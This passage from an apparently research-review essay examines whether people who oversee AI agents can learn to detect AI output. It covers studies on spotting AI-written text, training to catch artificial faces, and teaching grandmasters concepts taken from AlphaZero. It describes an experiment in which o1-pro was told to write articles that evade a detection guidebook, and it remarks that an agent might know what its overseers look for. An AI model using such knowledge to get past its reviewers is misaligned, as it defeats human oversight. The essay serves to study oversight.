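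Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that overseers will adapt to agents as everyone did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their point about speed is convincing for skills tied to one model, but less so for knowledge of the work itself.

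Anthropic's figures on expertise suggest that newcomers would lose most by leaving the work to agents. A newcomer who let agents do everything from the first day might remain a novice, and novices reached verified success only about half as often as intermediate users. Expert sessions succeeded only slightly more often than intermediate ones, so an expert who lost a little skill might still supervise an agent well.

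The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, since Mitchell and colleagues accept that shortcuts are practical and Dhanorkar and colleagues accept that some are risky. Whether shortcuts are safe depends largely on whether people use the time they save to check the work where a fault would do the most harm. A developer who skims a prototype but reads every line of a payment system uses their attention well, unlike one who has come to skim everything, even if both approve the same share of the agent's work.

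Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers preserve their skill by regularly doing the underlying work without AI, and by recording their own view before they see the agent's. They also suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance. They have not tested these measures on people who oversee agents.

### Spotting text that an AI wrote

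There is more direct evidence that people can learn to recognise a language model's writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o with the same headlines. Four people who seldom or never wrote with language models caught 57 per cent of the AI articles, but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones for AI. Five people who often wrote or edited with such models caught 93 per cent and mistook only 3 or 4 per cent. On the d′ scale used for the radiologists, the first group scored about 0.1 and the second more than 3. The researchers gave no training and never told anyone which answers were right.

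The five experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles. Some came from other models, and some had been rewritten to hide their origin. The table gives the percentage of AI articles each reader caught.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 97 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 87 |
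| 3 | 87 | 100 | 93 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

OpenAI released o1-pro while the experiments were under way, so none of the readers had seen a model of its kind. Four of them did about as well as before. For the last set, Russell and colleagues compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using the guidebook. The same four readers still caught at least 87 per cent of the AI articles, although Reader 1 now also suspected 23 per cent of the human ones. This is encouraging, because an agent might also know what its overseers look for. However, a model trained on the readers' verdicts would be a harder test.

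Reader 3 became much worse at telling AI writing from human writing. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both. Without feedback, Reader 3 could not find out that these clues had stopped working.

The others relied on different clues, such as overused words, unnatural quotations or how well an article flowed, so their mistakes seldom coincided. A majority vote of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Individually, the readers caught an average of 87 per cent of the AI articles. Five readers with that accuracy and independent mistakes would catch 98 per cent by majority vote, and these five caught 99 per cent. A company with several overseers should therefore perhaps avoid training them all to look for the same signs.

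These readers were not fast. They earned $2 an article, or about $15 to $30 an hour, so each article took them roughly four to eight minutes, including writing a paragraph of explanation. It is also unclear how much of their skill came from using language models. The researchers had found one nearly perfect reader and recruited four more with a similar background. People who write and edit a lot may have been better at judging prose to begin with.

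A randomised experiment gives better evidence of learning. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short texts and tried to tell which text in each pair was by a person and which was by GPT-4o. About half the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right, and the rest only at the end. People who got feedback after each pair were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the others. Their odds of being right rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, enough to raise someone's chance of being right from 50 to 70 per cent by the end of the session. The other group did not improve.

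Feedback also corrected people's confidence. Without feedback, people did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below chance, but with it their most confident answers were more accurate. All the AI texts came from one model, so the experiment didn't test whether the skill carries over to other models.

Studies disagree on whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analyses 2,318 judgements of news from six families of models and concludes that people cannot. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators were right 87.6 per cent of the time on texts in nine languages. Experience may explain the gap, but the two studies used different people and different texts. A fair comparison would need experienced and inexperienced readers to judge the same texts. Testing Russell's five readers again on the latest models would show how long their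 skill lasted.

An overseer also has a harder task than these readers, because every line of an agent's log comes from an AI. Learning a model's usual style would help only if that style changed when something was wrong.

### Five minutes with artificial faces

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried a much shorter course, which took about five minutes. They pointed out typical errors in artificial faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then gave feedback on ten practice trials.

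The participants were either ordinary people or "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and judged whether it was real. Separate groups of 61 to 76 people took the test with or without training.

| Group | Artificial faces caught | d′ | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 1.6 |
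| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 3.0 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 4.3 |

Untrained people of ordinary ability did worse than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones, because the artificial faces looked more real to them. Training only brought them up to chance. Super-recognisers improved from chance to a d′ of 0.74, still below the d′ of 1 that radiologists reach after viewing a mammogram for half a second. Trained people also took nearly twice as long to answer. That hardly matters when checking a passport photo, but an overseer with a queue of decisions would get through about half as many in the same time.

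A second experiment, in which people saw a real and an artificial face side by side, had similar results. Trained super-recognisers picked out the artificial face 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for untrained ones. Ordinary people scored 42 per cent without training and 48 per cent with it, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The skill seems to depend on the program that makes the faces. Gray and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN3, while in an earlier study by another team, untrained super-recognisers did better than chance with faces from the previous version, StyleGAN2. Gray and colleagues expect training like theirs to help less as the visible errors disappear. They did not retest people later, though they mention another team's training whose benefit lasted at least 20 days.

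### Four grandmasters and a machine's ideas

The readers and face-watchers used ideas they already had, such as slang and teeth. An overseer who watched a model's activations might have to learn ideas that no person has yet. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such ideas to four of the world's top chess players. The researchers took the ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had become stronger than any human by playing against itself.

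The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They represented it as a list of numbers v, with one number for each activation in a layer, and searched for the simplest list that fitted the concept:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers. Making this sum small tends to set many of them to zero, which removes whatever isn't necessary for the concept.

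To make sure the concepts were new, the researchers then kept only those containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. To make sure someone could learn a concept, they taught it to another AI system and checked whether it helped that system with a task.

The grandmasters learned from chess positions that illustrated each concept. They first looked for the best move themselves and then studied AlphaZero's choice. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side. After studying such examples, all four players found moves like AlphaZero's more often, and their comments suggested they understood the plans.

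The study had only four players and compared each with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The players were also grandmasters with exceptional knowledge, and many of the new concepts combined chess ideas they already knew in ways that break the usual rules of good play. The study therefore does not answer Deroy and Auvray's question of whether people can learn to perceive something for which they have no concept.

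Schut and colleagues also never asked the players to read activations. A computer found the patterns and turned them into chess positions, a format the players knew thoroughly. Nobody in these studies practised reading activations or a probe's scores, even for an hour. Researchers who want to test weeks of such practice could use the same filter, first teaching each pattern to an AI system and then giving people only the patterns it was able to use.
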